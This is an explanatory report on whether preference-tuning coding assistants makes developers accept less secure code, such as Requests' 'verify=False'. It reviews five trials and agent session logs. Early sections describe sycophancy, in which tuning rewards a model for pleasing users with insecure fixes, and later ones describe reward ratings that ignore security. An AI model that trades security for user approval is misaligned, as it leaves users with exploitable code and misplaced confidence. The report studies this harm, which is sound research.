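# Does tuning coding assistants on user preferences make developers accept less secure code?

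## The question and the terms it needs

Coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write and change source code at a developer's request. Their makers first train the model on a large amount of text and code, then train it further to suit its users. Some of this later training uses signs that people liked the model's output, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a suggestion that a developer kept. It is an open question whether training on these signs leads developers to accept code with more security weaknesses than they otherwise would.

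A small example shows how it might. A developer is writing a Python script that uses Requests, a common library, to fetch records from a company server over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Before transferring any records, the library checks the server's certificate, which ties an identity to a cryptographic key. The company's staff made this certificate, so the library does not recognise it and the script stops with an error. The developer asks an assistant for help, and it suggests adding `verify=False` to the same line of code. The script now runs, the server returns a success code, and the developer accepts the suggestion and moves on.

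Requests' *Advanced Usage* warns that with that setting the library accepts any certificate a server presents, even one that has expired or belongs to a different host. Someone on the network can then pose as the server and read or alter the traffic, in what is called a man-in-the-middle attack. By default the script prints a warning that the request is unverified, but the records still arrive, so a developer in a hurry can easily ignore it. The secure fix is to point `verify` at a file that lists the company's own certificate authority, but the script keeps failing until the developer has found that file and named it correctly. The insecure version therefore looks better when the developer runs the code, which is the quickest way to check it.

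### What counts as a weakness

A security weakness is a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. Researchers usually classify weaknesses by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The case above falls under MITRE's *CWE-295*, which covers software that fails to validate a certificate or validates it wrongly. One of the entry's real examples is a router that downloaded its updates with certificate checking turned off, so an attacker could have supplied malicious firmware.

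To count weaknesses in bulk, researchers often use static analysis, which automatically checks code for known patterns of weakness without running it. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation* describes a rule that flags `verify=False` and its equivalent `verify=0`, and advises developers never to use either. The manual for Requests is more lenient, noting that the setting may be useful in local development or testing. The same line can therefore be a serious flaw in a payment system and harmless in a throwaway test, and a tool that checks only the line cannot distinguish these cases. Tools also miss some weaknesses. For this one, MITRE rates automated source code analysis as giving partial coverage and manual review as highly effective. Any figure for "the share of weak code" therefore depends on which tool or reviewer inspected the code.

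### Training on what people like

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training of a language model into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions rather than just continue a text. Preference tuning trains it to produce outputs that people choose, rate highly or keep. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves its performance on tasks that a machine can check, such as math problems. A commercial assistant may well have gone through all three, so it is hard for an outsider comparing two releases to attribute a difference to any one stage.

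Preference tuning trains a model on preference signals. A preference signal is any record of what a person liked that goes into training. It can be a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a mark on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". For code, it can also be an accepted suggestion or an edit that the developer left in place. Lambert notes that some applications use such records only to evaluate models, so a company that collects them may not be training on them.

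Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use these signals. Engineers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect human preferences between outputs, and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. The main model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage. If the people who supplied the preferences never noticed a missing certificate check, their preferences would not train the reward model to give lower scores when one is missing.

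*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferences need not be human. Lambert describes pairs that a program can build by itself, with a correct answer as the preferred output and a wrong answer as the rejected one. Running DPO on pairs of secure and insecure code would use the same mathematics as running it on developers' clicks, but quite possibly have the opposite effect on security. This report uses "preference tuning" to mean only training on what people like.

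Training on human preferences is known to carry a risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes it less accurate. A developer who types "just make this error go away" will probably be happy with `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking. Training on that reaction rewards the model for suggesting it.

### Completion, chat and agents

Coding assistants differ in how developers accept their code. Inline completion proposes a line or block at the cursor, and the developer takes it or keeps typing. Chat returns an answer that may contain code, which the developer moves into a file. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a codebase over many steps. GitHub, whose assistant Copilot comes in all these forms, classes completion and chat as assistive features that advise people while they work. Its agentic features can work without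 direct supervision, though they typically need a person's approval for sensitive actions such as merging finished changes. The guide for the VS Code editor suggests an agent for tasks that span several files and tools, and chat or inline suggestions for a question or a focused edit.

The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept. This is simple to log for inline completion. It is harder to log consistently in chat, where GitHub counts a click on the "Copy" button as an acceptance but does not count the keyboard shortcut for copying. An agent's edits go into the files automatically, and GitHub counts those lines separately. For these edits, the meaningful acceptance comes later, when someone reviews the changes and decides whether to keep them.

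The chance that accepted code contains a weakness also depends on how much code the developer accepts at once. Suppose each block of code that an assistant writes has a 2% chance of containing a weakness, independently of the others. A one-block completion then contains a weakness 2% of the time, while an agent's twenty-block change contains at least one about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), even though the model writes equally well in both cases. Rates from completion studies therefore don't apply to agents without an adjustment for size.

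### The weak share of accepted code

Three quantities organise the problem. Let w be the share of suggestions that are weak, a_w the acceptance rate for weak suggestions, and a_s the acceptance rate for secure ones. Then

weak share of accepted code = w·a_w / (w·a_w + (1 − w)·a_s)

The numerator is the accepted weak code, and the denominator is all accepted code. In an invented example, 30% of the assistant's suggestions are weak (w = 0.30). If developers accept weak and secure suggestions at the same rate, the two acceptance rates cancel and 30% of the accepted code is weak too. If they accept 50% of the weak suggestions (a_w = 0.5) but only 40% of the secure ones (a_s = 0.4), the weak share rises to 0.15 / 0.43, or about 35%. Many suggestions like the certificate one would produce this result, because the weak version runs and is therefore slightly more attractive.

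Preference tuning could change w by making the model write worse code, change a_w by making its weak code harder to reject, or do both. The table shows what happens to 1,000 suggestions in each case, again with invented figures.

| What tuning changes | w | a_w | a_s | Accepted | Weak among accepted | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
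| The model writes more weak code | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Weak code is harder to reject | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 430 | 150 | 35% |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 435 | 175 | 40% |
| Developers accept more of everything | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 150 | 30% |

The result is 35% whether the model writes more weak code or developers accept a larger share of it, so nobody could tell from the finished codebase which had happened. Strictly, the question is only about the change in acceptance. When w alone rises, developers end up with less secure code because of what the model writes, even though they judge it exactly as they did before. The remedies also differ. Better training data might lower w, whereas a warning in the editor can only affect a_w.

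A little algebra makes the separation cleaner. Written as odds (weak accepted code divided by secure accepted code), the formula becomes

odds = [w / (1 − w)] × [a_w / a_s]

The first bracket depends on the model and the second on the developer's choices. When a_w / a_s equals 1, review doesn't change the share of weak code. Review lowers that share when the ratio is below 1 and raises it when the ratio is above 1.

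The overall acceptance rate, which companies can see most easily, combines all of this. GitHub tells customers that a rising rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness". In the table, the rate rises from 40% to 43% when weak code becomes harder to reject, and all the additional acceptances are of weak code. In the last row, the weak share is unchanged, but 30 more weak pieces of code have entered the codebase, which matters because an attacker needs only one.

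### Acceptance and overtrust

Research on AI advice in other fields uses a similar pair of rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the probability of accepting correct advice and the false alarm rate as the probability of accepting incorrect advice; a_s and a_w are their counterparts for security. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The two rates should be kept separate because developers who accept the same share of secure code can differ in how well they tell it from weak code. One developer might accept 80% of both kinds, while another accepts 80% of secure code but 20% of weak code. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish the cases.

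The evaluator false positive rate is a related measure from studies in which people judge outputs without building anything with them. It is the share of wrong outputs that a human judge marks as correct. It resembles a_w, but "wrong" in these studies often means that a program fails its tests. The script with `verify=False` could pass all the tests its author wrote, and it would then not count as wrong.

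Overtrust here means accepting code, or rating it as secure, more often than its actual security warrants. A high a_w suggests overtrust but does not prove it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) argue against equating trust with acceptance, because trust is an attitude and people also accept code when they are short of time or the stakes are low. For example, a developer who knows what `verify=False` does and wants it for ten minutes of local testing has not overtrusted the code. To establish overtrust, a study has to compare developers' beliefs about the code's security with its actual security.

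### The experiment that would answer it

In the ideal experiment, researchers would make two versions of a model that already follows instructions. They would tune one on developers' real choices. The other would get no preference tuning or, better, the same amount of training on the same examples with the preference labels shuffled, so that the versions differ only in whether developers' preferences shaped them. The researchers would then randomly assign developers to one version without telling them which. If developers picked for themselves, hurried people or beginners might favor one version, and their habits of accepting code could skew the comparison.

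The developers would work for some weeks on tasks in which a weak solution and a secure one both run. A log would record every suggestion, whether the developer accepted it, and the code that remained at the end, since a person may accept a line and delete it an hour later. Reviewers who did not know which version had produced a suggestion would label it weak or secure. The log and labels would give w, a_w and a_s for each group. Asking the developers how secure they think their code is would add the evidence on overtrust.

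Even then, a_w could rise without any developer becoming less careful. Suppose half of the 300 weak suggestions in the starting row are blatant and developers accept 20% of them, while the other half are subtle and developers accept 60%, so that a_w = 0.40. If tuning replaces all the blatant ones with secure code, a_w rises to 0.60, while the weak share of accepted code falls to about 21%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) guards against a distortion of this sort by comparing evaluators' false positive rates only on problems where both versions of a model gave a wrong answer. The ideal experiment would likewise compare acceptance rates only on tasks where both versions wrote weak code. It could also insert identical weak suggestions into both groups' work. If the group with the tuned version accepted more of these, the cause would have to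 be a general loss of vigilance, because the code would be the same.

The study by Wen and colleagues comes close to this design in other respects. They compared the same model before and after RLHF and did not tell evaluators which version had produced an output. But the evaluators had up to ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. They were not asked about security, and they were not developers deciding what to keep in their own projects. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned people to write security-related code with or without an assistant. Those with an assistant tended to overrate the security of their work, but the trial did not test the effect of preference tuning.

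## Trials comparing code written with and without an assistant

At least five trials, including the one by Perry and colleagues, have compared code that programmers wrote with an AI assistant to code written without one. Finished code depends on what the model suggested, what the programmer accepted, and what the programmer changed afterwards, so these trials measure the overall effect of having an assistant. None of them compared a preference-tuned model with an untuned version of the same model. They are still relevant because they show how well people judge the security of code they wrote with help, and because at least one of them used a model that had no preference tuning.

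### Early trials with Codex

The three early trials all used Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, so the trials' results are weak evidence of how secure code from current tools is.

Perry and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant that ran on the model codex-davinci-002 and had 14 others work without it. About 85% of the participants were students. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short tasks. Five tasks counted toward the results: encrypting a string, signing a message, opening files only from a permitted folder, adding a row to a database, and formatting a number in C. Two raters graded every answer by hand.

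On four of the five tasks, the assisted group gave secure answers less often: 21% against 43% for encryption, 3% against 21% for signing, 12% against 29% for the folder task, and 36% against 50% for the database. The C task gave no clear result. Many mistakes came from accepting code that ran but was insecure. In the signing task, the assistant often chose a library whose own documentation included a warning that it was insecure. One participant took such an answer, worked out from an error message that an import was missing, wrote tests to check that the signature worked, and submitted it. For the folder task, the assistant's code typically checked that a path began with the right folder name but did not check for links that lead out of the folder. Participants who got this right already knew about the problem or found it on the web, which people with an assistant may have searched less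 often.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the assisted group's code "significantly less secure". When Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it. The p-value was 0.056, so a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the assistant made no difference, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. When they analyzed tasks individually in the same way, none of the five gaps was significant after correcting for multiple tests.

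The researchers report in their text that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group left the database open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. Their table of results puts the control figure at 21%. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. The gap between the groups is statistically significant if one person made the error (p = 0.041) but not if three did (p is roughly 0.3), so the result depends on very few people. The trial gives reason to think that this assistant did harm on these tasks, but does not prove it.

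Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a smaller Codex model, code-cushman-001. They randomly assigned students to work with or without it, and 58 handed in code, 29 in each group. Students had two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list stored as a linked list (a chain of items, each holding the memory address of the next). Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing which group it came from, and counted the weaknesses, classing as severe any on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

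The assisted group in this trial had slightly fewer severe bugs per line of code than the control group. The trial's best-known result, that critical bugs rose by at most 10%, is easy to misread because the 10% is the margin in a non-inferiority test. Drug researchers use such tests to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. They choose a margin and test whether the data rule out anything worse. The margin here was relative, so if the control group had 100 bugs in some amount of code, the researchers tested whether the assisted group had fewer than 110 in the same amount. The data ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). They narrowly failed to rule it out for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), which are the functions most likely to go into use.

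The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement, because students with the assistant wrote more lines, which lowers the number of bugs per line. Per compiling function, they had slightly more severe bugs than the control group, 2.21 against 2.09. Their total number of severe bugs in compiling code was much higher, 451 against 290, mostly because they got more functions to compile, 204 against 139.

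Sandoval and colleagues also found that accepted suggestions, some of them edited later, supplied 34% of the assisted group's lines and 36% of its bugs, so the suggested code was about as weak as what the students wrote themselves. For one bug, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, the researchers counted how often the assistant suggested it and how often students accepted it. Their counts add up to 230 buggy suggestions, of which students accepted 53, or 23%. This is the closest any of the five trials comes to measuring a_w, the acceptance rate for weak suggestions. The figure is rough, because the counts cover only students whose final code contained the bug, and one student saw it suggested 69 times. There is also no matching rate for safe suggestions, so we can't tell whether students were less likely to accept the bug than good code.

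Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub's commercial assistant on 25 people, all but two of them students. Each person had an hour for each of two problems in C, and used Copilot for only one. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to write code that processed a file of financial transactions. Two people checked the solutions by hand against a list of weaknesses and scored each solution from 0 (every weakness present) to 100 (none). The researchers had first tried CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, but it missed every weakness in their test samples.

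The median security score on the harder problem was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but only 18 people submitted a usable solution to that problem, and the p-value was 0.36. If Copilot had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in more than a third of such trials. Later papers nevertheless cite the result as a security gain on harder problems. On the easier problem, the median was 82 either way. Among the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it.

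### Later trials with working developers

Two trials from 2026 tested later models and recruited mostly professional programmers. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers through Freelancer, a website for contract work. The assistant was GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each developer wrote two Java programs, one with Copilot and one without AI. One program had to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other had to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, a protocol that lets a program read someone's data without having their password. For each program, 22 developers had Copilot and 22 did not. The researchers told all the developers that their programs would be judged on both correctness and security.

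Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot got a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. This difference remained significant (p = 0.007) after the researchers adjusted for experience.

Two reviewers checked the security of every program that worked or needed only small changes to work, and found none fully secure. In the connection task, no one in either group made the program verify that the certificate belonged to the intended server. Eighteen people with Copilot and 19 without it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or left the version unspecified. In the OAuth task, every program the reviewers checked lacked the same three safeguards, including PKCE, which confirms that the program collecting an access code is the one that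 asked for it. Copilot users did slightly better on a few points. For example, two people sent OAuth data over an unencrypted connection, and neither had Copilot.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot had no significant effect on security. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because a check that everyone fails cannot reveal a difference between groups. The result also doesn't account for how many working programs were produced. On the OAuth task, Copilot doubled the number of working programs, all of them insecure. A developer can stop once a program runs, but would presumably keep working on one that doesn't, perhaps fixing some weaknesses along the way.

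In the connection task, participants could make the Java equivalent of the `verify=False` mistake, which is to accept any certificate. Only one person with Copilot and two without it did so, probably because the researchers had already installed the server's certificate on every machine, so Java's default check passed. Nobody had to choose, as in the Requests example, between secure code that fails with an error and insecure code that runs. The low count is therefore weak evidence of what developers accept when they face that choice.

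The 44 developers knew that security counted, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received some sound advice and finished the task without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When this developer asked Copilot to double-check the code, it restored the normal certificate check.

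That exchange led the researchers to run a follow-up test on the 38 chat sessions they still had. They added one request to each, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the connection programs, Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases, fixed the one program that accepted any certificate, and added the missing server check 42% of the time. It did much worse on the OAuth programs, where it neither added nor mentioned the three safeguards that every program lacked.

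The researchers typed the request themselves, so the test measures what the model can repair when someone asks. It did not test whether developers would ask, or would keep the repaired code. The results suggest two separate problems. Copilot could usually choose a safe protocol version but often didn't unless asked, and on OAuth a general request for better security was not enough. Preference tuning could contribute to the first problem if people reward answers that run and rarely reward security they did not ask for. But a model that only imitates public code, much of which is insecure, might behave the same way.

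*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the five trials, with 159 developers from the freelance site Upwork. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's assistant Gemini, and a third used the paid version, which runs on a different model. All the participants built part of a small Python website where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers asked them to pay attention to security but did not tell them the study was about AI. Participants worked on their own computers and had two days to submit.

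Each working submission earned up to five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four weaknesses:

- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other users' browsers
- cross-site request forgery, in which another website triggers actions in a logged-in user's name
- poor checking of the data that users enter

The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences between the three groups were not significant (p = 0.077). The gap between paid Gemini and no AI was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065; 0.025 before correction). Jost and colleagues report no significant benefit, though their best estimate is a modest gain. After adjustment for experience and other factors, the chance of passing any one of the five checks was 36% without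 AI, 42% with free Gemini and 46% with paid Gemini.

Results varied widely by type of weakness. Without AI, 40% of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those using free Gemini and 20% of those using paid Gemini. SQL injection vulnerabilities were also rarer with Gemini. But more than 90% of submissions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, with little difference between groups. In their comments, 19 participants mentioned guarding against SQL injection and only four mentioned request forgery. Gemini seems to have helped most with weaknesses developers already knew to guard against, although the trial did not record their prompts and so could not test this.

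After assigning 189 participants to groups, Jost and colleagues removed 30 for breaking the rules on AI use. They then left out submissions that didn't work: six from the group without AI, 12 from the free Gemini group and three from the paid one. If weaker programmers were more likely to be excluded from one group, that group's average would look better than it should.

### How secure people thought their code was

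In four of the five trials, the researchers also asked participants how secure they thought their work was, which gives some evidence on overtrust. (Sandoval and colleagues asked only about background.)

Perry and colleagues found the clearest signs of overtrust. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. On the folder task, assisted participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more, rating their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

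This pattern may arise because trust makes people check less, or because people who know about security both trust the assistant less and write more secure code. Some of the evidence favors the second explanation. Participants without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task and 25% on the database task, while those with such experience copied 9% and 7%. On the signing and folder tasks, however, the two groups copied at about the same rate.

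Developers who are more confident in their code's security sometimes do write more secure code. In the trial by Asare and colleagues, people without Copilot were less confident in the security of their code on the harder problem, and their scores there were also somewhat lower. Similarly, developers in the Gemini trial rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, and actual security rose in the same order. All three groups were far too confident, given that they passed only about two of the five checks, but Gemini did not clearly widen the gap between perceived and actual security. Developers also trusted the free and paid versions about equally to write secure code.

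In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, every program was insecure, but most developers believed theirs was secure, with or without Copilot. On the OAuth task, 77% of people with Copilot agreed that they had solved the task securely, compared with 64% of those without it. On the connection task, 64% of people with Copilot agreed, compared with 77% of those without it. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in three of the 44 cases with Copilot and eight of the 44 without it. The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these judgements.

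| Trial | Assistant | People | Security, with v without | Confidence in security, with v without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | codex-davinci-002 | 47, mostly students | Fewer secure answers on four of five tasks (pooled p = 0.056) | Higher on every task |
| Sandoval and colleagues | code-cushman-001 | 58 students | Severe bugs per line at most 10% higher in code that compiled (p = 0.04) | No data |
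| Asare and colleagues | Copilot on Codex | 25, mostly students | Harder problem: 54 v 42 of 100 (p = 0.36); easier: 82 v 82 | Higher on the harder problem |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot on GPT-4o | 44 professionals | No fully secure program in either group | OAuth: 77% v 64% thought it secure; connection: 64% v 77% |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | 159, mostly working developers | 2.07 (free) and 2.26 (paid) v 1.81 of 5 (p = 0.077) | 5.41 (free) and 5.48 (paid) v 5.23 of 7 |

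### Why the results disagree

The trials disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Perry and colleagues found probable harm and Jost and colleagues found a probable small benefit, but both results narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial by Asare and colleagues was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably due to chance, and the rest could come from differences in trial design.

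The choice of task probably matters most, because it determines how many people would write secure code without an assistant, and so how much an assistant could harm or help. In the encryption task, 43% of people without an assistant wrote a secure answer, so an assistant could do harm. Few students avoid memory errors in C, with or without help. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on his team's trial and warns that such a high baseline of errors can hide a difference between the groups, and that the answer "could flip" for web software. Perry and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their only task in C was also the only one that showed no clear harm. In the Gemini trial, many developers got secure password storage wrong even though it was a well-known problem, which left plenty of room for an assistant to help.

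Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a harder problem settle for any solution instead of looking for a secure one, while the assistant's suggestions stay equally secure. If so, an assistant would make hurried people's code more secure and careful people's code less secure. Their data only weakly support this idea. Participants edited 17% of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem and 22% on the easier one, but they accepted about 84% of suggestions on both.

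Differences between students and professionals explain less than one might expect. The three early trials all relied mainly on students but came to different conclusions, while the professionals hired by Mousavi and colleagues produced no secure programs. Experience does seem to matter within a trial. In the Gemini trial, more experienced programmers wrote more secure code, although the paper puts the increase in the odds of passing a check at 43% in the text and 23% in the table for the same increase in experience. Security experience did not help in that trial, and participants who reported some scored slightly lower.

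Nearly all the researchers drew participants' attention to security. Perry and colleagues introduced their tasks as "security-related", Asare and colleagues told people to write secure code, and both 2026 trials gave similar instructions. Mousavi and colleagues did so because earlier research on password storage had found that developers need such a prompt. Only Sandoval and colleagues describe instructions that ask for working functions without mentioning security. These prompts can't explain why Perry and colleagues and Asare and colleagues disagree, since both mentioned security, but they do affect how far the results apply to ordinary work. People who know that someone will check the security of their code are probably more careful than usual, and they may accept more weak code when nobody has mentioned security.

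In all five trials, the control group could use the web, so the trials compare an assistant with a search engine. Depending on the task, a search might turn up a good manual page or an insecure forum answer. In the later trials, it was also hard to keep the control group away from AI. Mousavi and colleagues recorded everyone's screen and removed five of their 49 participants for breaking the rules, for instance by apparently using AI on the task meant to be done without it. Jost and colleagues had to rely on what people told them, and seven members of their control group admitted to using AI. If others used it without admitting it, the trial would understate Gemini's effect, whether good or bad.

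Results also vary in other kinds of study. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks. The main influences they name include how people word their prompts, how the task is specified and how expert the developer is. The average effect of having an assistant on security may therefore not mean much unless we know who used it and for what.

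### Comparing older models with newer ones

The assistant in Perry and colleagues' trial used codex-davinci-002, which OpenAI's index of its models listed, under the name code-davinci-002, as a base model suited to pure code completion. A base model has learned to continue text and has had no later training on what people like. The participants who were too sure of their insecure code had therefore used an assistant without preference tuning. This suggests that overtrust can arise without such tuning, though tuning may still add to it.

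It is less clear whether the models in the other two early trials were trained on preferences. Sandoval and colleagues describe their model as predicting likely next words and mention no training on preferences. Copilot in 2023 was also built on Codex, but GitHub could adjust this commercial product as it liked, and Asare and colleagues do not describe how GitHub had trained it.

Later assistants differ in how they were trained. Perry and colleagues noted that ChatGPT had an extra stage of reinforcement learning based on human comparisons between answers (RLHF). GPT-4o belongs to the same line of chat models, and Gemini is a chat model of the same general kind. The assistant without preference tuning seems to have made code less secure and people more confident, while the newer ones left security about the same or slightly better. This difference isn't necessarily an effect of preference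 tuning, though if it were, tuning would look harmless or even helpful.

The comparison cannot support this conclusion because the newer models had also been trained on more and better data and had been through other kinds of training. Suppose that a better base model raises the share of secure code by ten percentage points and preference tuning lowers it by six. The trials would show only a net gain of four points, not the loss from tuning. Other changes could hide a benefit from tuning in the same way.

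The way people used the assistants also changed. Perry and colleagues' participants typed requests into a separate window and copied the results across, whereas Mousavi and colleagues' developers had suggestions at the cursor, a chat panel and automatic fixes inside the editor. Every trial used different tasks and scoring methods, and most used different programming languages. The control groups differed too. In Asare and colleagues' 2023 trial, 19 of the 25 participants were using Copilot for the first time, so the control group was working normally without it. In the 2026 Gemini trial, only one of the 159 participants said they didn't commonly use any AI tool, so many in the control group were working without their usual tools, and most of that group would have liked AI help.

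Jost and colleagues' trial included both the free and paid versions of Gemini, with the same task and scoring. The two versions run on different models, and Jost and colleagues do not say how Google trained either, so the small gap between their results could come from size, training data, tuning or chance.

None of the five trials compared code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, two models OpenAI once offered that would have made a better test. OpenAI built the second from the first, using answers written by people and model outputs that human raters had given full marks. Training on top-rated outputs is a simple form of preference tuning. Giving each model to a different group of programmers, with the same tasks and the same editor, would have removed most of the differences described above. The human-written answers would still have made the result harder to interpret, since they train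 a model to follow instructions as well as to produce answers people like.

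## Records and reports of what developers accept in daily work

The trials gave people short, assigned tasks, and in most of them the researchers brought up security. Logs from real projects show what developers keep when they choose the work themselves and nobody reminds them to be careful. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 logged sessions in which 589 developers used coding agents on more than 700 public projects between January and September 2026. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Like the other sources in this section, the logs show how developers respond to an assistant's work, but none of these sources compares a preference-tuned model with an untuned one.

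### How much of an agent's code developers keep

The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session's prompts, replies, commands and edits. It also links the session to a commit, a set of changes the developer saves to the project's history. To trace the code, Baumann and colleagues took each file as it stood before the session, replayed the agent's edits in order, and marked every line the agent added. They then checked which marked lines were still in the commit.

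Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents replaced most of the rest before finishing. Excluding the lines that agents replaced, developers kept 65.4%, the closest measure in these logs to an acceptance rate.

The true share is probably lower, because the dataset omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely. The figure also depends heavily on the sample. In the first release, from April, only 44.3% of agents' lines reached a commit. The September release has more than three times as many sessions and a smaller share from Claude Code, so the rise could come from better agents or from different users.

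In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. That share grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Vibe coders committed 65.0% of the lines their agents wrote, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both the person and the agent contributed code. The researchers note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Part of the difference also follows from the definition, because rewriting even 1% of the committed code by hand moves a session into the shared category.

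Developers often objected to what the agent did. Baumann and colleagues had a language model label each prompt, and it classed about 46% as pushback, meaning the developer corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Developers also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The pushback figure is approximate, since the model matched the researchers' own labels on only 79 of 100 test prompts. The model was also told to count changes of requirements as pushback, so some of these prompts came from developers who had changed their minds.

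### What survival and pushback leave out

The labels do not record whether a developer objected to a security weakness or to a program that didn't work. The model's instructions include examples such as a failing test, a 404 error and an edit to the wrong file, but none about security.

Pushback can even count against secure code. In the Requests example, a developer whose script kept failing the certificate check might type "same error, try again", and the model would label that message a failure report.

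Developers may push back mainly on faults they can see. Pushback was most common, at 74% of prompts, in building user interfaces and debugging version-control records. Unlike a missing permission check, a misplaced button is obvious as soon as the page loads. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the version-control prompts came from a single project and interface work may attract complaints for other reasons.

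Survival is just as hard to interpret. A developer might delete a line because it is insecure, or because it is ugly or no longer needed. Researchers could use the raw logs to scan both the agent's lines that developers deleted and those they kept. If the deleted lines had a higher rate of weaknesses, developers would be filtering out weak code, whether or not they meant to. If the rates were equal, a_w / a_s would be about 1. Baumann and colleagues scanned projects before and after each commit, which leaves out the deleted code.

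They also had a language model rate the success of each session, and they suggest that such ratings could help train reward models. The five criteria were whether the agent did what the user asked, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, whether the code seemed correct and complete, and how smooth the experience was for the user. None of them mentions security. A reward model trained on these ratings would be unlikely to score secure code higher than insecure code unless the insecure code had caused visible trouble during the session.

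### Weaknesses in committed code

Baumann and colleagues counted weaknesses by running Semgrep, an open-source static analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit. They counted only findings that were new after the commit and in files it had changed, to avoid attributing existing problems to the commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached a commit | Findings introduced per 1,000 lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 lines |
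|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | n/a | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, almost entirely | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits, in which people wrote almost nothing, introduced about one finding in every 2,100 lines, almost four times the rate for code that people wrote alone. Commits shared between people and an agent introduced findings at a barely higher rate than human-only commits and fixed more old ones. Subtracting fixed findings from new ones leaves 0.07 per 1,000 lines for shared commits, 0.08 for human-only commits and 0.39 for vibe-coded commits. The higher rate is therefore specific to vibe-coded commits and does not apply to all use of agents.

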